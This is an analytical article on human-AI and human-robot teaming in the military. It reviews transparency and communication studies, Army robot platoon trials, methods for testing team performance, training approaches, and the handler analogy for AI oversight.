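Scouting can take two soldiers out of a squad of nine, which leaves seven to watch the ground. The robot also has to carry its own spare batteries. If it runs for three hours on a 10 kg battery, an eight-hour patrol requires two spares, which take up 20 kg of its load. If it breaks down while carrying 90 kg of the squad's equipment, each of the nine soldiers has to carry another 10 kg, or the squad has to leave some equipment behind. A robot that carries equipment therefore makes the squad faster only if it rarely fails or if the squad can do without its load.

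### The Autonomous Squad Member studies

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida studied what such a robot should show soldiers. Their Autonomous Squad Member was a small ground robot that moved with an infantry squad, and its displays followed the three-level transparency model.

In the 2015 study by Boyce and colleagues, 45 college students watched an icon of the robot move across a map in six simulated missions. Fifteen saw only the robot's current status, shown by four icons that turned from green to yellow or red, one each for sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Another 15 also saw zones on the map where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might affect the robot, or where conditions would help it. The last 15 saw all of this plus the robot's prediction of its status at the end of the route, and faded zones marking the robot's uncertainty.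 The simulation regularly paused for questions, such as which of the robot's resources had dropped most recently.

| Display | Correct answers to questions every group could answer | Trust before and after (11 to 77) | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 78.2% | 54.6, 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Status and zones | 78.4% | 57.2, 60.7 | 37.2 |
| Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 76.0% | 61.5, 60.1 | 41.4 |

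Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Their answers differed in a combined test, but not significantly on any single question. Students who could see the zones were much better at explaining why the robot had lost resources, but this comparison is unfair because the status display did not contain the answer. Trust rose only among students with the middle display.

The students' reports of what they used are more informative. Eleven of the 15 with the middle display named the zones as useful. With the fullest display, only three named the zones and 12 named the current status icons, while nobody mentioned the predictions or the uncertainty. The extra items may have led people to rely on the simplest part of the display and overlook information that others found helpful. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the predicted icons looked too much like the current ones. They consider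 the experiment best suited as a pilot for later work. Participants could only watch the robot.

Predictions were more helpful in the next study. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four displays while participants followed the robot and a simulated squad along a route with obstacles. Participants had the best situation awareness, and trusted the robot more, when the display showed the robot's predicted outcomes as well as its actions and reasons. Workload again did not differ between displays. The two studies suggest that predictions can help soldiers, but only those who notice them and can tell them apart from the robot's current state.

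The laboratory drew on the early findings to develop an icon-based "at-a-glance" module, which it used in later studies. The project's last study examined what happened when the robot was wrong. The US Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes participants watching several simulated squads, each with a robot, on a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing.

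Participants who saw the robot make an error trusted it less than those who never saw one, however much of its reasoning it displayed. They continued to rate its reliability lower after it stopped making mistakes, though their ratings slowly recovered. They remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the trials. Displaying more detailed reasoning increased trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

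Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the robot always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the result it expected. The researchers varied only whether it also shared its underlying logic. Participants didn't have to decide whether to follow the robot, and the simulated soldiers' correct responses made its mistakes easy to spot. On a real patrol, a soldier might not learn that the robot had misread a situation until after acting on its advice.

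Based on the three studies, a designer with limited time would do better to fix the robot's errors before adding detail to its explanations. It is still worth keeping a few icons that show what the robot is doing and what it predicts will happen.

### When the robot asks questions

Soldiers also have to give a robot information, such as that someone has just run into the building it is searching. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) tested two-way communication in a simulated search. People found a robot that both asked for and gave information more likeable and intelligent than one that only gave it. But they again performed worse with the robot they preferred, missing more targets.

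*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) examined the drawbacks of these exchanges more closely. Its 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, each watched a simulated street while a robot searched a building across the road. They had to identify the people, suspicious vehicles and obstacles that appeared, and warn the robot about anyone approaching the entrance so that it could chase them away.

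The robot also watched the street. When a person appeared, it judged how dangerous he was and whether he was passing by or trying to get in, then asked the participant if its judgment was correct. Participants who answered "no" chose from three other descriptions, one of which was always correct. For 15 participants, the exchange ended with their answer. For the other 17, the robot reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed. The researchers call these styles "directive" and "nondirective", but in practice they differed in whether the robot gave this reply.

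Everyone did one search with light traffic, in which something new appeared about every ten seconds, and one with heavy traffic, in which something new appeared about every five seconds.

| Result | No reply: light traffic | No reply: heavy traffic | Reply: light traffic | Reply: heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 75.0% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 49.4% |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 77.0% |
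| Time to identify a dangerous person | 4.2 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |

The two groups did about equally well at answering the robot's questions. But in heavy traffic, people whose robot replied took two seconds longer to identify someone dangerous. A person needed about ten seconds to cross the area, so the delay cut the time left to react from six seconds to four.

That was the only statistically significant difference between the groups in the table, and the researchers made many comparisons. Another passage in their report gives 60.0% where the table has 49.4%, so the drop in correct identifications may be smaller than the table shows. With 15 to 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference or exaggerate one.

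The study also measured the drawbacks of talking to the robot without the main benefit, because the participants' answers had no effect on what happened in the simulation. In a real search, an answer could send the robot to the back door in time to meet an intruder, which might matter more than missing a pedestrian. The results still support the rule that a robot should question a soldier on watch only if his answer could change what it does next, and should not reply merely to say that it agrees.

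### Trust and cohesion in a mixed team

Squad members rely on one another, and a robot may also change how they work together. In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) studied this in a simulated burning building. Two volunteers who had not met before worked with a navigator to find victims. One volunteer, the mission commander, led the team and recorded the victims, while the other, the safety officer, watched the gas levels. The navigator suggested a route when asked.

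The navigator was a researcher posing as another volunteer in half of the three-minute searches and a robot controlled by a hidden researcher in the other half. Both gave suggestions from the same list, so the robot was as good a guide as the human. Mission commanders still trusted the robot less than the human. Safety officers, who dealt with the robot less than the commanders did, showed no significant difference in trust, and neither group reported a change in workload.

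Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18), but the reported statistics are compatible with anything from about 1.3 fewer victims per search with the robot to 0.25 more. Teams also stood still to discuss their next move for about six seconds per search with the robot, compared with one second with the human. A team searching at the human-guided teams' usual rate would find only about 0.13 victims in those five extra seconds, roughly a quarter of the gap.

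Spenceley and Mehta also recorded the volunteers' brain activity and concluded that a robot fundamentally changes how a team works, which is a strong claim to base on small differences. At one recording site, for example, a measure of how closely the two volunteers' brain activity matched was 0.382 with the robot and 0.373 without it. They also tested many sites without correcting for the number of tests. The extra stops are easier to interpret. A commander who doubts the guide consults her human colleague more, and an infantry squad might have to hold that conversation in an exposed corridor.

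RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of the Army's plans to integrate soldiers and machines, expects the Army to learn from civilian uses of AI, but only with substantial adaptation. It also stresses how hard it is to build a cohesive small unit. In the best ones, a soldier instantly recognises another in the dark by his silhouette and gait. This recognition comes from long familiarity, which a robot could disrupt if a software update changed how it moved, or if the unit swapped it for another that looked the same but behaved differently. A squad could limit this problem by keeping the same robot, marking it clearly and practising with it after each update.

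There is little evidence that people and robots can form a cohesive crew. The U.S. Army describes a simulation at West Point in which three-person crews used an armed robot vehicle to hit targets. Two cadets ran the trials with other students, and the researchers collected questionnaires, recordings of speech and behaviour, heart rates and skin responses. The Army says the crews and their AI agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion", but it gives no figures. The researchers were looking for possible measures of trust and cohesion, so the study is better evidence that they can collect such data than that the robot improved the crew.

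Danger may also change soldiers' attitudes. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when forces on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed this. If the finding is right, a squad's trust in its robot during a quiet exercise may be a poor predictor of whether soldiers will rely on it in a firefight.

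### Trials with infantry robots

The US Army has gone further than simulations. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes its first infantry platoon built around robots, which an experimental company began to form in September 2023. The platoon's 18 soldiers used drones, wheeled robots with machine guns, and four-legged robots with cameras. In March 2024 they joined other units at Fort Irwin for mock battles against the training centre's opposing force.

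The ground section had nine soldiers for three armed vehicles and two robot dogs. Each vehicle had one soldier to operate it and another to lead the team and fire the gun. Two soldiers per vehicle is far from the estimates of how many vehicles one person can run, partly because soldiers controlled much of the equipment remotely. The robot dogs, for example, did not decide on their own where to go. The platoon's experience is therefore more useful for judging the burden of robots than for judging autonomous teammates.

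Young and Winstead write that the drone section had "tremendous success" in destroying enemy platoons and vehicles before soldiers fired a shot. They give no count of these successes, and no comparable unit fought the same battles without robots. Their claim that the ground robots drew enemy fire away from soldiers also lacks a count and a comparison.

The difficulties they report are more convincing, since a unit promoting its own equipment has little reason to invent them. Soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots could make first contact, which defeated the purpose of sending the robots ahead. The ground robots could not work far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal, and the unit had to plan its radio frequencies so that its own systems did not jam one another. The robots also needed to be tougher and easier to power. These observations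 come from exercises and do not establish how often such problems occur.

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, tried to collect systematic data. They surveyed 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing, and attached recorders and body cameras to some of those who used the equipment in mock battles. They were still analysing the results when the paper appeared.

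The researchers' questionnaire included items on, for example, whether a soldier would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. When they analysed the answers, those to one group of items did not fit the pattern expected of questions about trust, and some items combined two questions. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust.

The results for the equipment were clearer. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. At another, an armed robot dog malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to align its gun and finish a practice round. The paper doesn't give the number of flights or movements before these breakdowns, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. But the breakdowns suggest that a squad that may have just one robot should plan for losing it.

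Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reported that the Army intended to field such a platoon in the 2027 financial year. To judge the benefit, the Army would need to have similar squads do the same tasks with and without robots, then compare casualties, time taken, missed enemies and the hours soldiers spent looking after the machines.

### One building search

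Suppose a squad of nine has to search a four-room house and has an unarmed robot dog with a camera. One team of four watches the street and windows. The other team will enter the house, but until then one of its soldiers operates the robot and another guards him. The squad leader decides when the robot and the soldiers go in.

| Stage | What the robot does | What the soldiers do | When the next stage starts |
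|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Waits behind cover | Squad leader names the door, the rooms and a five-minute limit | Squad leader orders the robot in |
| Robot search | Looks into each room from its doorway and stops if it sees a person | Operator watches the screen; his guard and the others watch the house and street | It has looked into every room, seen someone or run out of time |
| Handover | Moves to an agreed corner, clear of the doors, and stops | Operator reports what it saw and which areas it couldn't see, then puts away the screen | Entry team leader repeats the report, and the squad leader orders the team in |
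| Soldiers' search | Stays still | Entry team searches every room | Entry team leader declares the house clear |
| Departure | Follows the last soldier out | Operator takes control again; his guard covers him | The squad and robot are behind cover |

The street team reports to the squad leader by voice and never has to answer the robot. If someone runs in through the back door, the squad leader tells the operator, who redirects the robot. The robot sends the operator only three messages: "person seen", "way blocked" and "room viewed". It should never report a room as "clear", because a camera in a doorway can't see behind a wardrobe.

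The difference matters even with a good camera. Suppose each room has a 10% chance of hiding one person, independently of the others, and the robot would detect 80% of such people and never gives a false alarm. After it sees nobody in a room, the chance that someone is there is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

The chance that at least one person is still hiding in any of the four rooms is about 8%, down from 34% before the robot went in. The robot has made the search much safer, but a squad that walked in with its weapons lowered would still risk being surprised.

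The handover from the robot to the soldiers is the most awkward moment. At Fort Irwin, soldiers tended to act too early, so the squad leader's order has to be the only signal to enter. If the robot detects a gunman and the squad comes under fire, the squad leader can skip the rest of the search, but the operator still has to stop the robot before soldiers share a corridor with it. If the operator is wounded, his guard takes the controls, stops the robot and locates it before moving it again. Every operator's guard therefore has to know how to run the robot.

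**Losing the robot.** Suppose the signal disappears as the robot reaches the third room. The robot should wait 30 seconds and then return to the last place where it had contact. The soldiers should treat the third and fourth rooms as unsearched, and be more cautious about the third than they were before. If walls cut the signal in 5% of empty rooms, but the robot loses contact in 50% of occupied rooms because someone may disable it, silence raises the chance that the room is occupied from 10% to

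(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

In a house with thick walls, where the robot loses contact in 30% of empty rooms and 65% of occupied ones, a lost signal raises the chance that a room is occupied to only 19%. The squad can interpret a lost signal much better if it has tested the robot in similar buildings.

Nobody should enter early to rescue the robot. The squad leader can send in the entry team with the usual precautions, or withdraw the squad and leave the robot behind, where an enemy might take it. "We don't want a robot wandering off the battlefield," Lieutenant General Robert Rasch says in Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*. He also worries about an adversary taking one over. The robot should therefore stop moving, lock its controls and erase its map and recordings after an agreed time without contact. The squad must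 also warn neighbouring units that it has lost the robot, so that they don't mistake it for one still under friendly control.

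## Testing whether the team does better than its members alone

To test whether a human-AI team does better than its members alone, a unit has to compare people working alone, the agent working alone, and people working with the agent. All three need the same missions, information and time limit, and the time limit has to cover preparing data and checking the agent's output. If the agent can't do the whole job, as with a robot that can't clear a house by itself, the unit can only compare soldiers with and without it.

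Researchers say a team shows augmentation if it does better than the people alone, and synergy if it also does better than the agent alone. Augmentation may be enough when law or policy requires a person to decide, because the agent can't decide alone. But the unit still needs to test the agent alone to find out whether people are correcting its mistakes or adding to them.

A contest between people and AI does not test whether a team of both would do better than either alone. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives no DASH-3 score for people working with an AI tool. Officers reviewing the best tool's plans might have caught its few errors, but they might also have rejected good plans.

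*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why the third score matters. The experiment used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks, and two of those tasks had opposite results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
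| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone did better on the hotel reviews than the team did. Without the AI-alone scores, the reviews would look like the greater success, because working with the AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

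### The average result across experiments

Their meta-analysis combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

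People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such gains were more likely to be published. The second makes teams look slightly worse than they are, because when people and AI are almost equally good, the higher of their two scores is partly luck.

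The results varied widely. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better member on decision tasks, which involved choosing from fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better on creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Drafting a course of action is a creation task and approving one is a decision task, so a test of planning software should score them separately.

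In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

The same researchers have since studied generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Only 171 of the results, or about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have done.

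In this analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI agent found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers it rechecked.

Neither average applies directly to a squad or an aircrew. The 2026 analysis excluded Wizard-of-Oz studies, which supply much of the evidence on crews, and Hughes and Habli found that most experiments on human-AI teams pair one person with one AI.

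Most participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and it didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without such feedback, teams did worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams did better (*g* = 0.30), though the data are also compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain this result. The result is still a good reason to test a team again after it has practised.

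### A test plan

The plan below is a judgment, since nobody has tested it as a whole. The unit first chooses some missions that are typical of its work and some that are unlike any its staff or the agent has encountered. Someone outside the development team should write the unfamiliar missions and keep them secret so developers can't tune the agent to them.

A crew can't plan the same mission twice without remembering it, so the testers divide the missions into two sets of similar difficulty, A and B. Half the crews plan set A alone and set B with the agent, while the other half do the reverse. In each half, some crews start with the agent and others without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both arrangements equally. The agent also plans every mission by itself.

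The testers then plant errors of known severity in some of the agent's plans, from a wrong unit name to a route through a minefield. This lets them measure how often crews catch serious errors without waiting for the agent to make one. Suppose 2% of the agent's own plans have a serious error, and crews catch 24 of 30 planted serious errors. About 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4% of plans would go ahead with a serious error. This estimate is rough, because 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 61% to 92%. Crews who meet many errors in one day may also check more carefully than they would in normal work.

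The graders shouldn't know whether a plan came from people, the agent or both. The testers should put every plan in the same format, then ask the graders to guess who wrote each one. If the graders guess much better than chance, they are not really blind to the source.

Counting valid plans is not enough, because some errors matter far more than others. Suppose the agent alone writes ten flawed plans in 100, four of them serious, while the team approves 14 flawed plans, one of them serious. If a serious flaw is *k* times as harmful as a minor one, then

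harm from the agent alone = 6 + 4*k*

harm from the team = 13 + *k*

The team does less harm when *k* is greater than 7/3 (about 2.3), even though it approves more flawed plans. The 2024 meta-analysis recommends this kind of weighting for work in which rare errors have severe consequences.

The testers should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, as in the comparison of operators A and B, and ask the crew for quick workload ratings at the busiest moments. In some missions, the testers should switch the agent off without warning, time how long the crew takes to produce a workable plan, and compare the result with that of crews who never had the agent.

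After several weeks of practice, the same crews repeat the test on new missions. Another group should practise without the agent, since people also improve without it. After every software update, the agent repeats a fixed set of missions alone, and several crews repeat the team test.

### How many trials are enough

A record without serious failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trial has a chance *p* of serious failure, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

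95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a team has no serious failures in 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. With none in 300 trials, the bound is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answers. A team that has completed 60 missions without a serious failure might still fail in one mission out of 20. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

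Comparing two arrangements also takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of valid plans from 80% to 90%, a test needs about 200 independent missions for each arrangement. It may need fewer if each crew works under both arrangements, because differences between crews then matter less.

Trials are independent only if, once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the others. Sixty runs of one river crossing aren't independent. If the agent misjudges the depth of that river, it may fail every time, and if it judges the depth correctly, the runs are little evidence of how it would do at other rivers. Sixty missions by one crew have a similar problem, because one officer who always checks the bridges can give the crew a clean record that other crews wouldn't match.

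A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a test is worth:

effective number of trials = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *N* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number each crew completes, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same crew. The table shows how many independent trials 60 clean trials would be equivalent to if *ρ* were 0.3.

| Crews | Trials by each crew | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
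|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 38 | 8% |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 61% |

The same correction applies to scenarios. According to the Department of War, one vendor's 6,000 or more solutions in DASH-2 covered only about 20 problems. If any serious flaw in one solution appeared in every solution to the same problem, 6,000 solutions without a serious flaw would count as only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 14%, rather than the 0.05% that 6,000 independent trials would give.

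### Varying the pilot's control in STAR-SKY

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a flight simulator built to study how pilots and AI should share control. Participants flew a Rafale fighter on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air, and avoid missiles and closed airspace. The researchers varied who controlled the aircraft's height and heading, and measured mission results, workload, stress and situation awareness.

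| Arrangement | Performance score | Missed strikes | Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies unaided | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Pilot can switch on a simple autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommends taking over; pilot accepts or rejects | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

Varying control while keeping the mission almost the same is a sound basis for a test. But the paper lists the flights in the table's order, then a second round in the same order, and doesn't mention varying the order between participants. Practice alone could therefore have produced this ranking. The second round could help separate the effect of practice from the effect of control. If only practice mattered, people should have done better unaided on their fourth flight than with the AI on their third. The paper averages the two rounds, so readers can't check whether they did.

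It also does not give the number of participants or the spread of their scores. The smallest number of strikes per arrangement that fits all three percentages is 24. If there were 24, people missed only one more strike with the autopilot (three) than with the AI (two).

The experiment also did not test the AI alone. The closest test would use STAR-SKY's automatic mode, in which the AI can take control under preset conditions.

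### What a study of four analysts can establish

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system that uses a language model to answer questions from a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment. It works without an internet connection, so analysts could use it with classified material. Four air force image analysts, each with at least four years' experience, took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual beside them. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average.

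The system scored 8 in 7.1 minutes. The abstract says this matches "the human score", but it matches only the lowest of the four human scores. The system was that fast only when it gave just the letter of each answer. When it had to add a short justification, which an analyst could use to check the answer, it took 20.3 minutes, while the fastest analyst took 15.

The analysts then wrote a report on a target by hand and rated the mental demand at 6.0 out of 7. They didn't use the system for either task. The study therefore shows that the system can run on a modest computer and answer most of the questions in one short test, and that these analysts find writing the report demanding. It doesn't show that the system would reduce their workload or errors. The scores also pose a problem for later tests, because analysts who already score 10 can't score higher with help.

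Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to have the same analysts write the report with the system's help. Even if the system made no difference, all four would by chance do better the second time in about one such study out of 16. Practice would make that more likely, since they have already written one report by hand. To account for this, the researchers would need other analysts who start with the system, but few people in Brazil have the necessary training.

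### A checklist for reading a claimed success

Someone reading a claimed success, such as the early reports of faster decisions at MASH, should ask:

1. Are there scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI? If the last is missing, the claim is about the AI and not about a team.
2. Did all three have the same missions, information and time, and did the time include preparing data and checking plans?
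3. Were the people experienced in the task, and had they practised with the agent?
4. Did some people use the AI first and others use it second?
5. How many different crews and scenarios were there, as opposed to runs or solutions?
6. Did the graders know which plans the AI had written?
7. How many serious errors did people accept, and how many sound recommendations did they reject?
8. What happened to the crew's workload and results when the agent failed?
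9. Is the score for a typical tool or for the best of several?
10. Has the software changed since the test?

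## Training people and introducing the agent into operations

A good test result applies to the people, missions and software version in the test. A unit that wants the same result has to train its own people with the agent and check whether the benefit holds in its own work. A cautious introduction has seven steps. The unit explains the agent's limits, lets people practise with it, rehearses its failures, runs it in parallel with the existing method, gives it authority over one narrow job, reviews the results, and then widens or withdraws that authority. Experiments provide some support for the first three steps, but the other four rest mostly on judgment.

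### Explaining limits and practising

People often wrongly expect an AI teammate to perform flawlessly, according to a 2021 finding cited in *TG of the Month*, an article from HFES, a professional society for human factors research.

Reading about an agent's limits can help, but it may make people too cautious. In the reconnaissance game that Bowers and colleagues used, people who read a six-page description of the agent scored about as well as those who practised with it, but controlled it more directly. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Many gave the agent all the dangerous work and settled for a safe score of about 1,300, which ruled out the large bonus for finishing early.

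Some people practised with the agent in a round where they could experiment freely and nothing was at stake. They were later more willing to let it choose its own priorities, but they typically didn't understand how it selected targets, and they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written information, structured training and free experimentation. This is sensible, but they didn't test the combination.

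Early guidance also seems to help. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared guided and self-paced practice on an unfamiliar logistics game. When trainers showed people early on how to use the AI's help, those people teamed with it much more robustly and tended to score higher. The AI made the most difference when people used it in the highest-stakes periods of the game. The abstract gives neither scores nor participant numbers, so it doesn't show how large these benefits were.

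Two earlier pilot studies by an overlapping group of researchers give an example of guided practice. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) used a virtual-reality game in which players design railway lines for two growing networks at once. An agent could build lines or move trains when a player asked. In the first pilot, all eight volunteers completed the same tutorial, and four then practised as they liked. The other four asked the agent for specific tasks on the experimenter's schedule, and in a second session they had to make a move through the agent every 30 seconds.

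In the test sessions, all four guided players used the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four self-paced players used it. If guidance had no effect, a split this favourable to it would occur about one time in 14, given that five of the eight players used the agent. In the second pilot, five more people had guided practice, and all used the agent.

However, the guided players in the first pilot did not perform better. These pilots measured "teaming" by how often people called on the agent compared with how often they acted themselves, and people who have just spent a session calling on it every 30 seconds may keep the habit. The 2025 result is more encouraging because scores tended to rise too. A unit should still judge its training by people's decisions rather than by how often they use the software.

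In a study reported in 2013 by Stewart, a US Army research psychologist, 62 Army drone operators who were finishing their training learned to write reports on enemy sightings and battle damage. Those whose guidance tapered off learned better than those who directed their own training. The best way to taper it seemed to depend on how familiar the report was. The experiment supports guided practice in general, but it doesn't show how to train people to work with an AI partner.

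### Rehearsing the agent's failures

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two ways of preparing people for failures. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, 30 crews flew a simulated drone with a human posing as an artificial pilot. Each crew flew one training mission, then a series of missions with staged failures.

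In coordination training, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual, in the hope that its crewmates would pick up the habit. In calibration training, the pilot's behaviour lowered the crew's expectations, while other parts of the training encouraged them to keep working with it when it failed. The remaining crews had ordinary training.

Crews with coordination training shared more information before anyone asked for it, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Calibration training kept crews' trust in the pilot steadier, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training. So warning people that the agent will make mistakes may not be enough, and they also need to practise the exchanges that reveal those mistakes. However, the pilot taught good habits by example, which real software could do only if it could already anticipate its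 crewmates' needs.

The National Academies committee judged that simulation would be critical for training both people and agents, partly because trainees can experience events that rarely occur in the real world. A platoon's rehearsals should include failures that its planning software doesn't flag, such as a route through a minefield or a cyber-attack like the simulated one that most drone crews missed.

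### When person and agent adapt to each other

In co-learning, the agent learns as well as the person, whereas in ordinary practice only the person does. A platoon leader might learn that her planning software underestimates walking times in forest, while the software learns from her corrections that she wants 15 spare minutes before every meeting point. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* distinguishes learning to do the task from learning to work together, and hypothesizes that effective teams need both.

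*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment with a rescue robot in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. One possible reason is that understanding helps only if it changes a decision that affects the result. For example, a searcher may learn why a robot turns left without getting better at finding victims.

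Maathuis and Cools also built a mathematical model of co-learning for military operations. It tracks six quantities, including the person's expertise, the AI's competence and the person's workload. They ran it on an invented case in which a planner and an AI assess whether a cyber-attack on air defences would do too much harm to civilians. With the values they chose,

rate of change in the AI's authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

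At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the AI's authority grows at a rate of 0.18. The researchers wanted authority to fall whenever uncertainty spiked. But if uncertainty jumped to 1 and the other two values stayed the same, authority would still grow at a rate of 0.0175. By this formula alone, authority falls only after trust or shared awareness has dropped.

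In the simulation, the AI's authority rose cautiously for about half an hour. Trust then collapsed too quickly for the oversight process to reduce that authority gradually, so it fell abruptly. The simulation included no people and no working AI system that adapted to them, so it can expose a weak rule but can't show that co-learning works. It suggests that a unit should use a separate rule to reduce the agent's authority when conditions become uncertain, without waiting for people to lose trust.

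An agent that keeps adapting is hard to test because its behavior changes after it passes. It may also have adapted to a platoon leader who has since left. A practical compromise is to let the agent learn during training, freeze it for operations, and test each new version before anyone depends on it.

### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with AI systems whose reasoning they can't fully inspect should see themselves as handlers instead of users. Wood bases this on the partnership between people and working animals, especially dogs. A dog handler expects some unpredictability, learns the animal's strengths and weaknesses through long training, and is responsible for what happens when she uses it. Wood argues that this approach makes responsibility easier to trace and suits war better than a list of dos and don'ts.

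Handlers would also need to know what kind of trust a mission requires. Wood separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral character, which covers sincerity and ethics. The same highly lethal drone might seem trustworthy to an army fighting another army but not to peacekeepers. A targeting system with safeguards for civilians may be more ethical even if those safeguards make it strike less reliably.

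Wood concedes that machines and animals differ, and treats the comparison as a first step toward seeing AI systems as collaborators. Several differences matter in practice. Software can gain new abilities and lose old ones overnight after an update, which doesn't happen with a dog. A handler can often see that a dog is tired or frightened, while a language model can present a disastrous route as fluently as a safe one. If one dog misses a certain explosive, another may find it, but all copies of a program may miss it. An enemy can also corrupt the data of many copies at once.

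Responsibility is even harder to assign. A dog usually has one handler, but a whole staff may use the same planning software, and each officer may assume that someone else is watching it. Naming one handler solves that problem, but it doesn't give her the power to correct the software's training or refuse a system her superiors have bought. She should answer for how she uses the software, while its developers and the commanders who introduced it answer for their own choices. Otherwise the title of handler could be used to blame the most junior person involved.

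The analogy fits a squad's robot better than it fits planning software, because a robot has a body, a place and usually one operator. For both, a unit can borrow the idea of qualifying the person and the agent as a pair and retesting them when either changes.

### Preparing for time pressure

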